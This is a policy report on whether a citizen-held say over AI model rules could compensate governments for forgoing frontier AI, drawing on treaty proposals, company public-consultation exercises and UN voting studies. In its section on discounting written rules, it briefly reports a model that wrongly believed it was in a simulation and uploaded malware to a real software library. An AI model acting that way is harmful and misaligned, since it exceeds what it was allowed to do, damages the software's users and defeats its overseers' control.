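# Citizen participation as compensation for AI restraint: why governments may place little value on it

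## The offer and the argument against it

Citizen participation as compensation for AI restraint is a proposed way of getting states to accept an international agreement on AI. Some states would promise not to build the most capable AI systems, and in return their people would gain a say in the values that developers elsewhere give the systems they continue to build. The proposal combines two mostly separate discussions, one about what governments could offer each other to slow an AI race and one about how ordinary people could help govern AI.

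The main objection to the offer is that it compensates a country's citizens rather than its government. The government signs the agreement and gives up the programme, but its citizens receive a say that the government cannot trade, threaten to use or bargain with. If the objection holds, a government would place little value on the offer, however much its people might like it.

### What restraint would ask of a state

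AI restraint is a state's commitment not to develop, or to stop developing, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. Most proposals turn that commitment into a rule about computing power. Training a stronger model usually takes more arithmetic, and inspectors could count the chips that do it because they come from a concentrated supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023, with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per training run. The EU's AI Act already uses the top figure to identify models that pose "systemic risk", but it attaches duties to them without forbidding them. Several of the treaty proposals would let only a joint international laboratory build models above a second threshold, and one would ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A state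 that signed one of the stricter treaties would have to stop its own companies' largest training runs and let outsiders check that it had.

The request would probably come from the leading states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China sign first and then press the remaining states to join. A cap on computing power would not stop AI from advancing, Finke notes, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under the cap. Finke also expects signatories to insist on a right to withdraw, and recommends that a state be able to leave on four months' notice. Any payment would therefore have to keep the state convinced that staying is better than leaving.

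If every state accepted restraint on the same terms, each could count the others' restraint as its reward. The need for compensation becomes acute when one state or group of states keeps frontier AI and offers others something for their restraint. This report calls that side the offering state, and a state that accepts restraint the forgoing state. The forgoing state gives up economic growth and military capacity that it might have had, comes to rely on systems that foreigners control, and must trust the offering state not to use a widening lead to break its promises. Compensation is whatever the forgoing state receives that makes accepting restraint better for its government than refusing.

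The usual model is the nuclear bargain. In his "Atoms for Peace" address to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower said the United States would promote the peaceful uses of the atom while working to contain its dangers. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspections in exchange for a claim to assistance with civilian nuclear technology. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) applies Eisenhower's pattern to AI, with the United States and its democratic allies in the lead. In the nuclear case, the reactors, fuel and training went to governments or bodies they controlled, whereas a say for citizens would go to the citizens themselves.

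No government had announced a bargain of this kind by early December 2026, nor any limit on building frontier AI. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents; ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quoted the two official statements, which differ mainly in that Washington's has "Super Intelligence" where Beijing's has "AI". Before the next summit US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for coordination to keep AI under human control, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US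 relations* (2026), while Donald Trump opposed global regulation of the technology, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both men wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried his remarks). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, as its title shows, but that claim needs caution: The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework on AI risks by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.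 A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for his country's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and none of them caps development. The most concrete restraint that month came from a company, when Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

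### What the offering state could pay with

Benefit sharing means giving other countries part of what AI yields. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, trained people), access to finished systems, and money from the proceeds. Two of the motives they list bear directly on restraint. A leading state could make access conditional on adopting common safety standards, and it could calm a race by making defeat seem less harmful. Other proposals add security guarantees, such as protection in a conflict or defensive technology. Still others offer "seats at the table", meaning places in the bodies that decide how to test, build or use frontier systems.

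Most of these have drawbacks as compensation for restraint. Computing power could help a state build the systems it has promised not to build. Access is safer for the giver, but the giver can usually cut it off, and Clare and colleagues warn that some arrangements create dependencies which frontier states could use to influence the recipients. Money is the most flexible for the recipient, but it may not address the complaint that most countries have little influence over a technology they will have to live with. A say of some kind is the obvious answer to that complaint.

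How much a say matters depends on whether it shares benefits or power. Benefit sharing in the narrow sense leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, while power sharing shifts it towards the receiver, for instance by giving another state a right to decide how the leader may use its most advanced models. The line is blurry, because a large enough payment that nobody can take back also gives the receiver power. A seat on an ethics working group that only offers advice is a benefit, while a seat with a vote that can stop a model's release is power. A state with a serious AI programme of its own has reason to hold out for power, since benefits that depend on the leader's goodwill may stop once the leader no longer needs the deal.

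A binding say for citizens fits neither category well. The offering state would lose some control over its own systems, but the other government would not gain that control.

### Who holds the say

Citizens would be offered a say in value specification, which means deciding and writing down how an AI model should behave. Developers already do this in published documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These documents cover what a model should refuse, whose instructions prevail when a user and a company disagree, and how to treat contested political or moral questions. Developers then train their models to follow them. Without this say, people in a state that agreed to AI restraint would use systems shaped by these choices without having made any of them.

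Value specification is narrower than control over AI because it leaves out how fast companies build, who may buy access and how armies use the systems. A government worried about its security might care far more about these than about the wording of a model's rules. That alone would limit how much restraint it would accept in return for a say over values, whoever holds that say.

A voice could be held by a state or by citizens. A state-held voice is a vote or seat exercised by a delegate who acts on a government's instructions, as an ambassador does at the United Nations. A citizen-held voice is a say exercised by members of the public who take no instructions from their government, for example through a mass online consultation. Companies have tried small versions of public input, and DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta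 among those that have experimented with it. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* suggests using the companies' own models to ask hundreds of millions of people questions, including what AI should never be allowed to do. It adds that the heads of those companies may be the best placed to run such an exercise, ahead of elected leaders.

The form of participation that gets the most attention is the citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lottery to mirror a population hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* traces the design to two ideas, random selection and reasoned debate among citizens, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore and others have argued for combining. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, a well-known case, started from a national target for cutting emissions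 and produced concrete policy proposals. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* uses that convention to argue that assemblies are suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuing those values, partly because this work does not ordinarily require members to diagnose a technical emergency quickly. If that is right, this is close to the best task for an assembly, and the doubts about offering one as compensation concern something other than its suitability for the task.

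### What advocates of citizen participation ask for

Two proposals from 2026 show what advocates want from giving citizens a global say. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Audrey Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the frontier laboratories and national governments. Landemore teaches at Yale, and Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs. Their proposal concerns the speed of development, not the content of a model's rules. They describe a race between companies inside a race between Washington and Beijing, in which each side would gladly slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. They argue that such trust requires a way to check what laboratories are doing and a witness whom all parties believe. Evaluators engaged by the laboratories, using risk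 thresholds the laboratories set, cannot reassure a rival government.

Landemore and Tang present their assembly as a source of assurance, not as payment to a state for holding back. In their account, the reward for restraint is the other side's restraint, and the assembly is meant to help each side trust the other's restraint.

The Citizens' Track is a campaign to build public deliberation into the international governance of AI. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, summarises the 2026 white paper he wrote with three co-authors for the Iswe Foundation. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is scheduled for July of that year. Davies and his co-authors ask officials to create "docking points", places in the official process where governance bodies would consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations around the world. They also want funders to support community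 assemblies and the institutions that would connect them to global meetings. In return they promise AI models and policies closer to what diverse publics want, more agency for communities, and stronger accountability through public pressure.

Davies also does not argue, at least in his summary, that a government would accept restraint in exchange for a say for its people. He warns that AI governance without the public will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash, and he claims that participation can cut through deadlock between states. His docking points would oblige officials to listen and respond, but not to comply. A state could offer that while giving up little, and the government asked to accept restraint would notice.

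### The argument

The argument against using a citizen-held voice as payment needs one more term. Leverage is the ability to change what another party offers by what one can grant, withhold or threaten. The argument then runs:

1. Governments value a say over AI systems for the leverage it gives them.
2. A say gives a government leverage only if the government can direct how it is used, trade it or withhold it.
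3. Governments can do none of these things with a citizen-held voice.
4. So a citizen-held voice compensates a government little for accepting AI restraint.

Suppose a medium-sized state gives up its frontier AI programme in exchange for a vote on the board that approves the rules for the offering state's models. Its ministers can promise that vote in return for cheaper chips, or use it to hold up an approval until a trade dispute is settled. Governments have been able to trade such votes for benefits in other international bodies. If the state instead receives a hundred places in a global assembly for citizens chosen by lot, its ministers cannot promise what those citizens will support, and the citizens may recommend something the government dislikes.

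Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, provided the assembly is independent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to offer an assembly as compensation, because its credibility also depends on its independence. Landemore and Tang want a body that no government controls so that rival governments can believe it. If a designer let governments choose or instruct the members to make the offer more attractive to them, it would in effect be an offer of state-held voices.

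A negotiator can sometimes get better terms by pointing to a public at home that would reject worse ones, so premise 2 is open to challenge even though it looks obvious. But the argument depends mostly on premise 1. Governments want things other than leverage, and if a citizen-held voice brings enough of those, it could still be worth giving something up for.

The conclusion is about citizen participation as compensation for AI restraint. A deal on restraint needs a government's signature, and a benefit that reaches only the people helps secure it only to the extent that the government cares about that benefit. An assembly might still write better rules for AI than a committee of diplomats, and people may be owed a say even if their government gains nothing from it.

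Three replies defend the offer, and each disputes premise 1. The first is based on legitimacy, the belief held by some audience that a body or an arrangement has the right to make rules. A government might accept a citizens' say because it makes the whole agreement easier to defend and more likely to last. The second is based on domestic credit, the political support that leaders gain at home for a benefit their people receive. A prime minister could campaign on having won the public a voice over the AI systems they use every day. The third is based on narrative control, a government's power over which accounts of itself and of events its people and outsiders encounter. A government that wants to weaken a rival's narrative control could highly value a channel through which the rival's citizens speak for themselves, without their government's permission. The rival would see the same channel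 as a disadvantage, and it may be the state whose restraint matters most to the agreement.

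## Value and leverage: when a say is worth something to a government

The replies to premise 1 describe what a government might gain from citizens having a say. Whether those gains are enough depends on how much the government needs before it will sign.

A government considering a deal compares it with its walk-away value, which is what it expects to have if it refuses. It accepts if the deal leaves it at least as well off. For AI restraint, the benefits it receives must together at least equal what it loses by stopping its frontier programme. That loss is its walk-away value minus what it would have if it stopped and received nothing.

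Some states give up much more than others by agreeing to AI restraint. A country whose laboratories are far behind gives up little, because it would probably have used foreign systems anyway, while a country near the frontier gives up a real chance of leading.

A benefit adds to the value of an offer only if the government would go without it after refusing. Clare and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI's benefits widely and quickly, and note that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A state that offered ordinary access to such products would be offering little that the other government did not already have.

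Threats can also make the condition easier to meet. If the offering state threatens to cut off a country's existing access unless its government accepts restraint, refusing becomes worse, and the government may sign without gaining anything. Such an agreement would be fragile, because the government would have reason to withdraw once the threat weakened.

### Why a say could count as payment

Scholars of international relations have long argued that a powerful state can gain consent by giving up some control. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) examines how leading states rebuilt international order after major wars. In its account, the winner has a surplus of power and can dominate the other states, leave them to their disputes, or try to build an order that they will accept. To win their acceptance, it must ease their fear that it will dominate or abandon them, which it does by joining institutions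 that limit how it can use its power. In return, the weaker states commit themselves to an order that suits the winner and may outlast its advantage.

The United States after 1945 is the main example. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank), although it could have relied much more on its own power. Ikenberry calls such orders partly "constitutional" because they limit what a state can do with a temporary advantage, so the losers can accept a loss without risking everything. A state that held back on AI would be in a similar position to those losers, possibly permanently, and would have the same interest in limits on the winner.

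In the mid-1990s the political scientist Joseph Grieco sought to explain why countries such as France and Italy had agreed to share a currency with a stronger Germany. He argued that weaker partners want "voice opportunities", his term for rules that let them press their concerns effectively, so that cooperation does not turn into domination. Before the euro, Germany's central bank in effect set interest rates for much of Western Europe. A common central bank would give Germany's neighbours seats on the body that set those rates.

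In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of Ikenberry's book, Schweller (2001) doubts that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit a dominant state's power. If he is right, the weaker states that agreed to join them either got less than they thought or joined for other reasons, such as protection. A state offered a say in return for AI restraint would have to ask whether that say would change anything the offering state did.

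The postwar bargain may also be harder to repeat with AI. It came after a war had settled who was strongest, whereas a deal on AI restraint would come while states were still competing. A government with a capable programme might think it could win or get better terms later. Ikenberry himself notes that weaker states may prefer to wait if they expect the leader to decline. He also expects institutional bargains to work best when the gap in power is large and the parties are democracies, which can bind themselves more credibly. The United States and China fit neither condition well. A say over model rules would also limit the stronger state in fewer ways than the institutions he describes.

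### The parts of a say's value

A say can be worth something to a government in several ways. Adding them up gives a rough formula for its value, V:

V = a × p × G + E + L + K + N

- p is the chance that the say changes a decision, compared with what the decision would have been without it.
- G is what the government would gain if the decision changed in the way it wanted.
- a, which runs from -1 to 1, is how far the holder of the say wants what the government wants.
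- E is what the say fetches in trade, including anything the government gets by withholding it or threatening to use it.
- L is the value to the government of a more legitimate agreement.
- K is the domestic credit its leaders receive.
- N is the effect on narrative control, its own or a rival's.

The product a × p × G is the say's influence, meaning the value of the changes it makes to decisions. If a body makes many decisions, the formula adds up the product for each one. E is the leverage. Premise 1 of the argument amounts to the claim that only E is large enough to matter.

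A delegate who follows instructions has an a of about 1. Citizens who agree with their government on some questions and disagree on others might have an a of 0.5. If they mostly want the opposite of what the government wants, a is negative, and a more effective say (a higher p) makes the government's loss larger. L, K and N can be negative too.

Adding the parts together is a simplification because they depend on one another. A panel that developers always ignored would add little to the legitimacy of an agreement and bring a leader little lasting credit. A very low p therefore tends to reduce L and K as well as influence.

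### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a government would lose 100 by accepting restraint, and the offering state has promised it money and access worth 70. To fill the gap of 30, the offering state can add either a seat for the government on the body that approves model rules or a panel of the country's citizens with the same formal powers.

| | State seat | Citizen panel |
|---|---|---|
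| a (shared aims) | 1 | 0.5 |
| p (chance of changing the decision) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| G (gain if it changes) | 200 | 200 |
| Influence, a × p × G | 10 | 5 |
| E (value in trade) | 25 | 0 |
| Total before L, K and N | 35 | 5 |
| Still missing from the 30 | 0 | 25 |

With the seat, the government accepts with a surplus of 5, but with the panel it refuses unless L, K and N total at least 25.

The seat is worth 30 more than the panel. Only 5 of that comes from the citizens' different aims, and the other 25 from trade. If the seat brought less than 20 in trade, the government would refuse it as well as the panel. In this example, then, a say held by the state is good compensation mainly because other governments will give something in exchange for it, as they have for votes in other international bodies.

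The panel could also fill the gap without leverage or any contribution from L, K or N. If p rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the panel's influence would be worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 200 = 30, exactly the size of the gap. The same rise in p would hurt a government whose citizens mostly disagreed with it. With an a of -0.5, the panel would be worth -30 and the shortfall would double to 60.

### Value without leverage

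Governments often welcome benefits that give them no leverage. If a foreign donor delivers medicine to a country's clinics, the health ministry cannot bargain with doses that patients have already taken, but it still gains because fewer people are ill and it no longer has to pay for the treatment. So showing that something gives a government no leverage is not enough to show that it is worth nothing to that government. Premise 1 is about a say, so the example does not refute it, but anyone defending the premise has to explain why a say is different from medicine.

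Unlike the medicine, a say does not relieve a ministry's budget. Nearly every government wants its people to be healthier, but governments disagree about how an AI model should discuss religion or their own record. A say also has to change somebody's decision before it has any effect, whereas the medicine works whether or not anyone else agrees. In the formula, a and p are both close to 1 for medicine but may be much lower for a citizens' panel.

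The euro is a harder case for premise 1 because it involved a say. The Maastricht Treaty forbids the governors on the European Central Bank's council to take instructions from any government, so France could not openly promise its governor's vote in return for a favour elsewhere. France still wanted the seat, even though it offered little leverage. One likely reason is that a governor appointed in Paris would give French conditions more weight than the Bundesbank did, so France could expect interest rates that suited it better. This supports the idea that governments value influence. But the French state chose its governor and would not choose the members of a citizens' panel, so the case leaves open whether governments would value influence as much when citizens drawn by lot hold it.

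A government might also want its people to help shape AI as an end in itself. Clare and colleagues call this motive technological self-determination. As a precedent, they cite the right to self-determination in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. That right belongs to peoples, not governments, so a voice held by citizens fits the motive well in that respect. However, their main remedy is to give countries the resources to shape AI themselves, and a state that accepts AI restraint gives up some of its ability to do so.

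A more defensible version of premise 1 is that, apart from leverage, a say over AI systems gives most governments little that they value. Some evidence on how much influence a say brings is already available, because developers have asked the public about their models' rules and reported what they did with the answers.

### How far public input has changed model rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, an open-source platform for large online deliberations, and sought a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

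OpenAI has consulted people more often. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, the company attributed some of the changes in the new version to pilot studies with about 1,000 people. A larger effort followed in August. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Participants each read 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each one and explained their choices, but they did not review the Model Spec itself.

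OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies by applying the Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec in two ways, one led by a researcher and the other fully automated, and sent the proposals through internal review. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

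The 80% figure is not an estimate of p. High agreement leaves less room for influence, because consulting people changes nothing when they already want what the developer has written. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary on a commercial site, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule keeps that condition and clarifies that content for a broad audience is allowed on any subject, including a specific politician or party. Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI did not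 adopt this because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another secondary account, reports the same three outcomes.

The political-content rule shows why a matters. A ruling party might dislike a foreign AI system that helps its opponents write campaign material about its leader. Such a party would count the clarified rule as a loss, even if the country's citizens had asked for it.

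A forgoing state would also want to know how much its own citizens' answers counted. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged roughly 37 participants each. For the forgoing state, the relevant p is the chance that its own citizens change the outcome, which in a worldwide exercise is smaller than the chance that the participants as a whole do.

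Later work by OpenAI's researchers shows how a minority view can disappear. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) built a method of scoring replies from the criteria that the 2025 participants had written and rated, and tested it with 982 people, including 297 new participants from 31 countries. The method's preference between two replies matched an individual participant's a little over 60% of the time and the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. So a score that tracks the group fairly well can still be a poor guide to what any one member prefers.

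Hitzig and colleagues also published a shorter set of criteria, with at most four per prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility with one another. They acknowledge that this set often reflects the dominant views among participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full set, a request to explain the relevant Islamic context conflicted with a request to leave out religious commentary, and the short set included neither. If Senegal's government cared about that context, the developer would not find it in the short set. The dataset is a tool for measuring and debating differences between people's wishes and a model's behaviour, and it does not commit OpenAI to removing those differences.

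The rules that matter most may also be the hardest for the public to change. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would be less likely to adopt proposals the higher they reached in the Spec's order of authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts hard rules at the top of that order, where neither users nor outside developers can override them. These are mostly prohibitions on things like contributing to catastrophic risks or causing direct physical harm. Lower down are defaults, such as tone or objectivity, which users can change by instructing the model. A government would probably care more about the hard rules, because its people and companies cannot get around them. If so, p is lowest where G is highest, and public input is most effective on settings that users can already change themselves.

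OpenAI keeps the final decision. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from various departments approves the final text. The company says that many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and organised consultations, so p is above zero.

Anthropic relied more on chosen experts for its current rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank colleagues at Anthropic and external reviewers. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen external reviewers, including two Harvard law teachers, a California judge and a Vatican official. One of the law teachers, Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic has been open that the document, unlike a legal constitution, does not flow from the governed. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*,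 published by the California Law Review, is more critical. It argues that the constitution leaves Anthropic to decide, and that such a thorough document makes questions look settled when they should remain open to public debate.

### What would make the say worth more

A citizens' panel could have a much higher p if somebody with money or legal authority backed its choices. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three model constitutions from drafts submitted by laboratories, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted US federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative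 business. The first council could only choose between finished drafts, but later councils could amend the constitutions already selected.

To use this as compensation, the United States would have to let people from the forgoing state help choose rules for models that the US government buys. That would be a real concession, but a forgoing state with a large public sector could set up its own council and attach the same condition to its own contracts without accepting AI restraint. Places on the American council would be worth more to a small state, whose contracts would be too small to make a developer change its model.

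G also needs a discount, because a written rule does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. Askell and colleagues say that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, and Frazier calls such documents very effective. But Harvard Gazette reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, conceded that Claude does not always follow its constitution. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. OpenAI likewise says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the text. A say over one company's rules would also leave other developers' rules unchanged, and these differ. Microsoft's code of conduct, published in September 2026, rejects the idea of legal personhood for AI, whereas Anthropic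 says in its constitution that it is uncertain about Claude's moral status.

A more basic problem for the offer is that people can already have this sort of say without a deal. OpenAI consulted residents of 19 countries without asking their governments to stop building anything. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum, and says the company is exploring pilots with other countries. A government that wants foreign AI systems to suit its people better may be able to get some of that directly from a developer.

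These opportunities are part of the government's walk-away value, so an offering state can count only what its offer adds to them. In the invented example, suppose that citizens already have a p of 0.05 without the deal. The deal would then have to raise p to 0.35 for the extra influence alone to close the gap of 30. None of the consultations that OpenAI and Anthropic have run bound the company to adopt what participants wanted.

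## What governments gain from votes they control

In the invented example, E, what a government could get by trading its vote, was 25. The best evidence that real governments gain from such trades comes from the United Nations Security Council, which can authorise sanctions and military force. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so even the United States has to win over some of the ten.

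### What a Security Council seat brings in aid

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, tested whether a developing country gets more foreign aid while it sits on the Council. They compared each country's aid during its time on the Council with its aid in other years, after removing changes that affected every country at once or followed a regional trend. Comparing members with non-members would have been misleading, because regional powers such as Brazil win seats far more often than countries such as Laos or Paraguay. The data cover combined US economic and military aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid starting in 1960.

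On average, a country received 59% more US aid and 8% more UN aid while it was on the UN Security Council. The 59% figure is imprecise. If a seat made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time. The 8% figure can't be distinguished from zero. Kuziemko and Werker put the typical gain at about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN, in mid-1990s prices.

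These averages combine quiet years with years of crisis, when the gains were much larger. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the group with the fewest articles, members got almost no extra US aid. In the group with the most, which includes the Korean War and the 1991 Gulf War, their US aid rose by nearly 170% (about $45 million) and their UN aid by 53% (about $8 million). The US increase falls to about 110% when the analysis controls for national income, which is available for fewer countries. Governments start campaigning for a seat years ahead and cannot know whether a crisis will fall in their term, so the difference probably reflects what their votes were worth at the time.

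The timing of the aid helps rule out two other explanations. If countries won seats because their standing was already rising, aid should have risen before the election. If serving on the Council made donors more aware of a country's needs, aid should have stayed high after the term ended.

| Year | Estimated US aid compared with the country's usual level |
|---|---|
| Year before election | 4% lower |
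| Year of election | 52% higher |
| First year on the Council | 55% higher |
| Second year on the Council | 104% higher |
| First year after the term | 22% higher |
| Second year after the term | 16% higher |

The second year on the Council is the only single year in which aid clearly differs from its usual level, and the two estimates after the term are too uncertain to show a lasting gain. But the election year and the two years of service combined brought significantly more aid than the three years before and after them. Members cannot stand for immediate re-election, so a government loses its seat on a fixed date even if it has good relations with donors.

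The UN aid is harder to explain, because the Council does not control the agencies that distribute it. Kuziemko and Werker found the clearest effect at UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which gave Council members 63% more in the busiest years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, and the economists concluded that the US government was probably rewarding members through an agency it influenced.

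### Payment for voting the right way

More aid for Council members does not prove that anyone bought a vote. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues looked for a link between aid and the votes themselves. They recorded how every member voted on 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015, including drafts that failed. For each year, they separated the temporary members that agreed with the United States on every vote from those that disagreed at least once.

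Members that always agreed received about 42% more US aid than countries outside the Council, after allowing for each country's usual level. They also received about 51% more in loans from each of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where the United States has the largest vote. Members that disagreed even once received no significant increase from any of the three. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant for US aid and IMF loans, but not for World Bank loans.

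In this study, membership by itself raised US aid by about 18%, much less than the 59% that Kuziemko and Werker had estimated. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 18% figure excludes military aid and counts money paid out instead of money promised. Even so, 59% is probably more than any member can expect, since much of the reward seems to go to members that vote as Washington wants.

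How the United States directed money to Council members depended on its relations with them. Tanzania, which often voted with the United States elsewhere in the UN, saw its US aid rise from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975. When Ecuador served in 1991 and 1992, its president was critical of Washington. The United States cut its direct aid, but World Bank lending to Ecuador rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, the year before its term. Dreher and colleagues argue that American leaders send money to unfriendly governments through international lenders because voters are less likely to notice. Cuba, which opposed the United States on every resolution Washington cared about, received nothing from either the United States or the international lenders.

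Dreher and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the money caused the votes. A government that is moving closer to Washington might both vote with it and receive more aid for that reason. To reduce this problem, they accounted for how often each country had sided with the United States in the General Assembly, where all UN members vote. This lowered the estimated increase in US aid from 42% to about 33%.

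Having a vote can also hurt a government. Yemen lost US aid after refusing to support the use of force against Iraq, and in 2017 Donald Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted against the United States over Jerusalem. E can therefore be negative for a government that depends on a powerful state and wants to vote against it.

These results also show why a government cannot count the full value of both influence and trade for the same vote. If it sells its vote on a resolution, it cannot also use that vote for its own preferred outcome, unless the buyer wants the same thing. In the invented example, the seat's 10 for influence and 25 for trade would have to come mostly from different decisions. A sensible government would sell its vote only on matters it cared little about.

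Some governments seek a seat on the UN Security Council even though it would not bring them aid. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, found that states that give more aid are more likely to win election. When the Netherlands campaigned in 1998, it handed out laminated cards showing how much aid it gave. A rich donor can't expect to receive aid for winning, so it must want something else, such as prestige, information or influence over decisions. This counts against the strongest form of premise 1, although governments that give aid for other reasons may gain votes as a side effect. These governments would also control the seats they compete for.

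### The 1995 vote on the nuclear treaty

The nuclear bargain is a closer parallel to AI restraint, because the states that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons also had a vote on whether the arrangement would last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a majority of its parties to decide, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The five recognised nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent, but they were a small minority of the nearly 180 parties, so they needed the votes of states without nuclear weapons.

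When the conference opened in New York in April 1995, many of those states thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, and Arab governments objected to a permanent treaty while Israel stayed outside it. Some non-aligned countries preferred extending the treaty for a series of fixed periods, which would have let them press the nuclear powers again at each renewal.

They obtained several concessions. Just before the conference, the nuclear powers renewed their assurances to states without nuclear weapons, and the Security Council acknowledged these in a resolution. At the conference, South Africa, which had dismantled its own small arsenal, proposed tying the extension to principles on disarmament and stronger reviews. The final package set 1996 as the target for a treaty banning nuclear tests and called for talks on ending production of material for nuclear bombs. The United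 States, Britain and Russia also sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. In return, the conference made the treaty permanent without a formal vote.

Supporters of a permanent treaty probably could have won without making concessions, since Canada had already gathered more than 100 co-sponsors, a majority. But a treaty that dozens of members had opposed would have been weaker, so the nuclear powers had reason to make concessions to reach consensus as well as a majority.

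The promises were worth less than they seemed. China tested a nuclear weapon three days after the conference ended, and France resumed testing that September. States concluded a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The talks on bomb material have produced no treaty, and the Middle East has no such zone. After 1995 the non-nuclear states could still complain at reviews or threaten to leave, but they could no longer withhold the extension. A government that accepts AI restraint would do better with a recurring vote, such as one on each new version of the model rules, than with one major vote at the start.

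### When a state's vote is worth almost nothing

A seat in a shared institution gives a government leverage only if someone needs its vote, and a leading state can design the institution so that it gives up very little of its own power.

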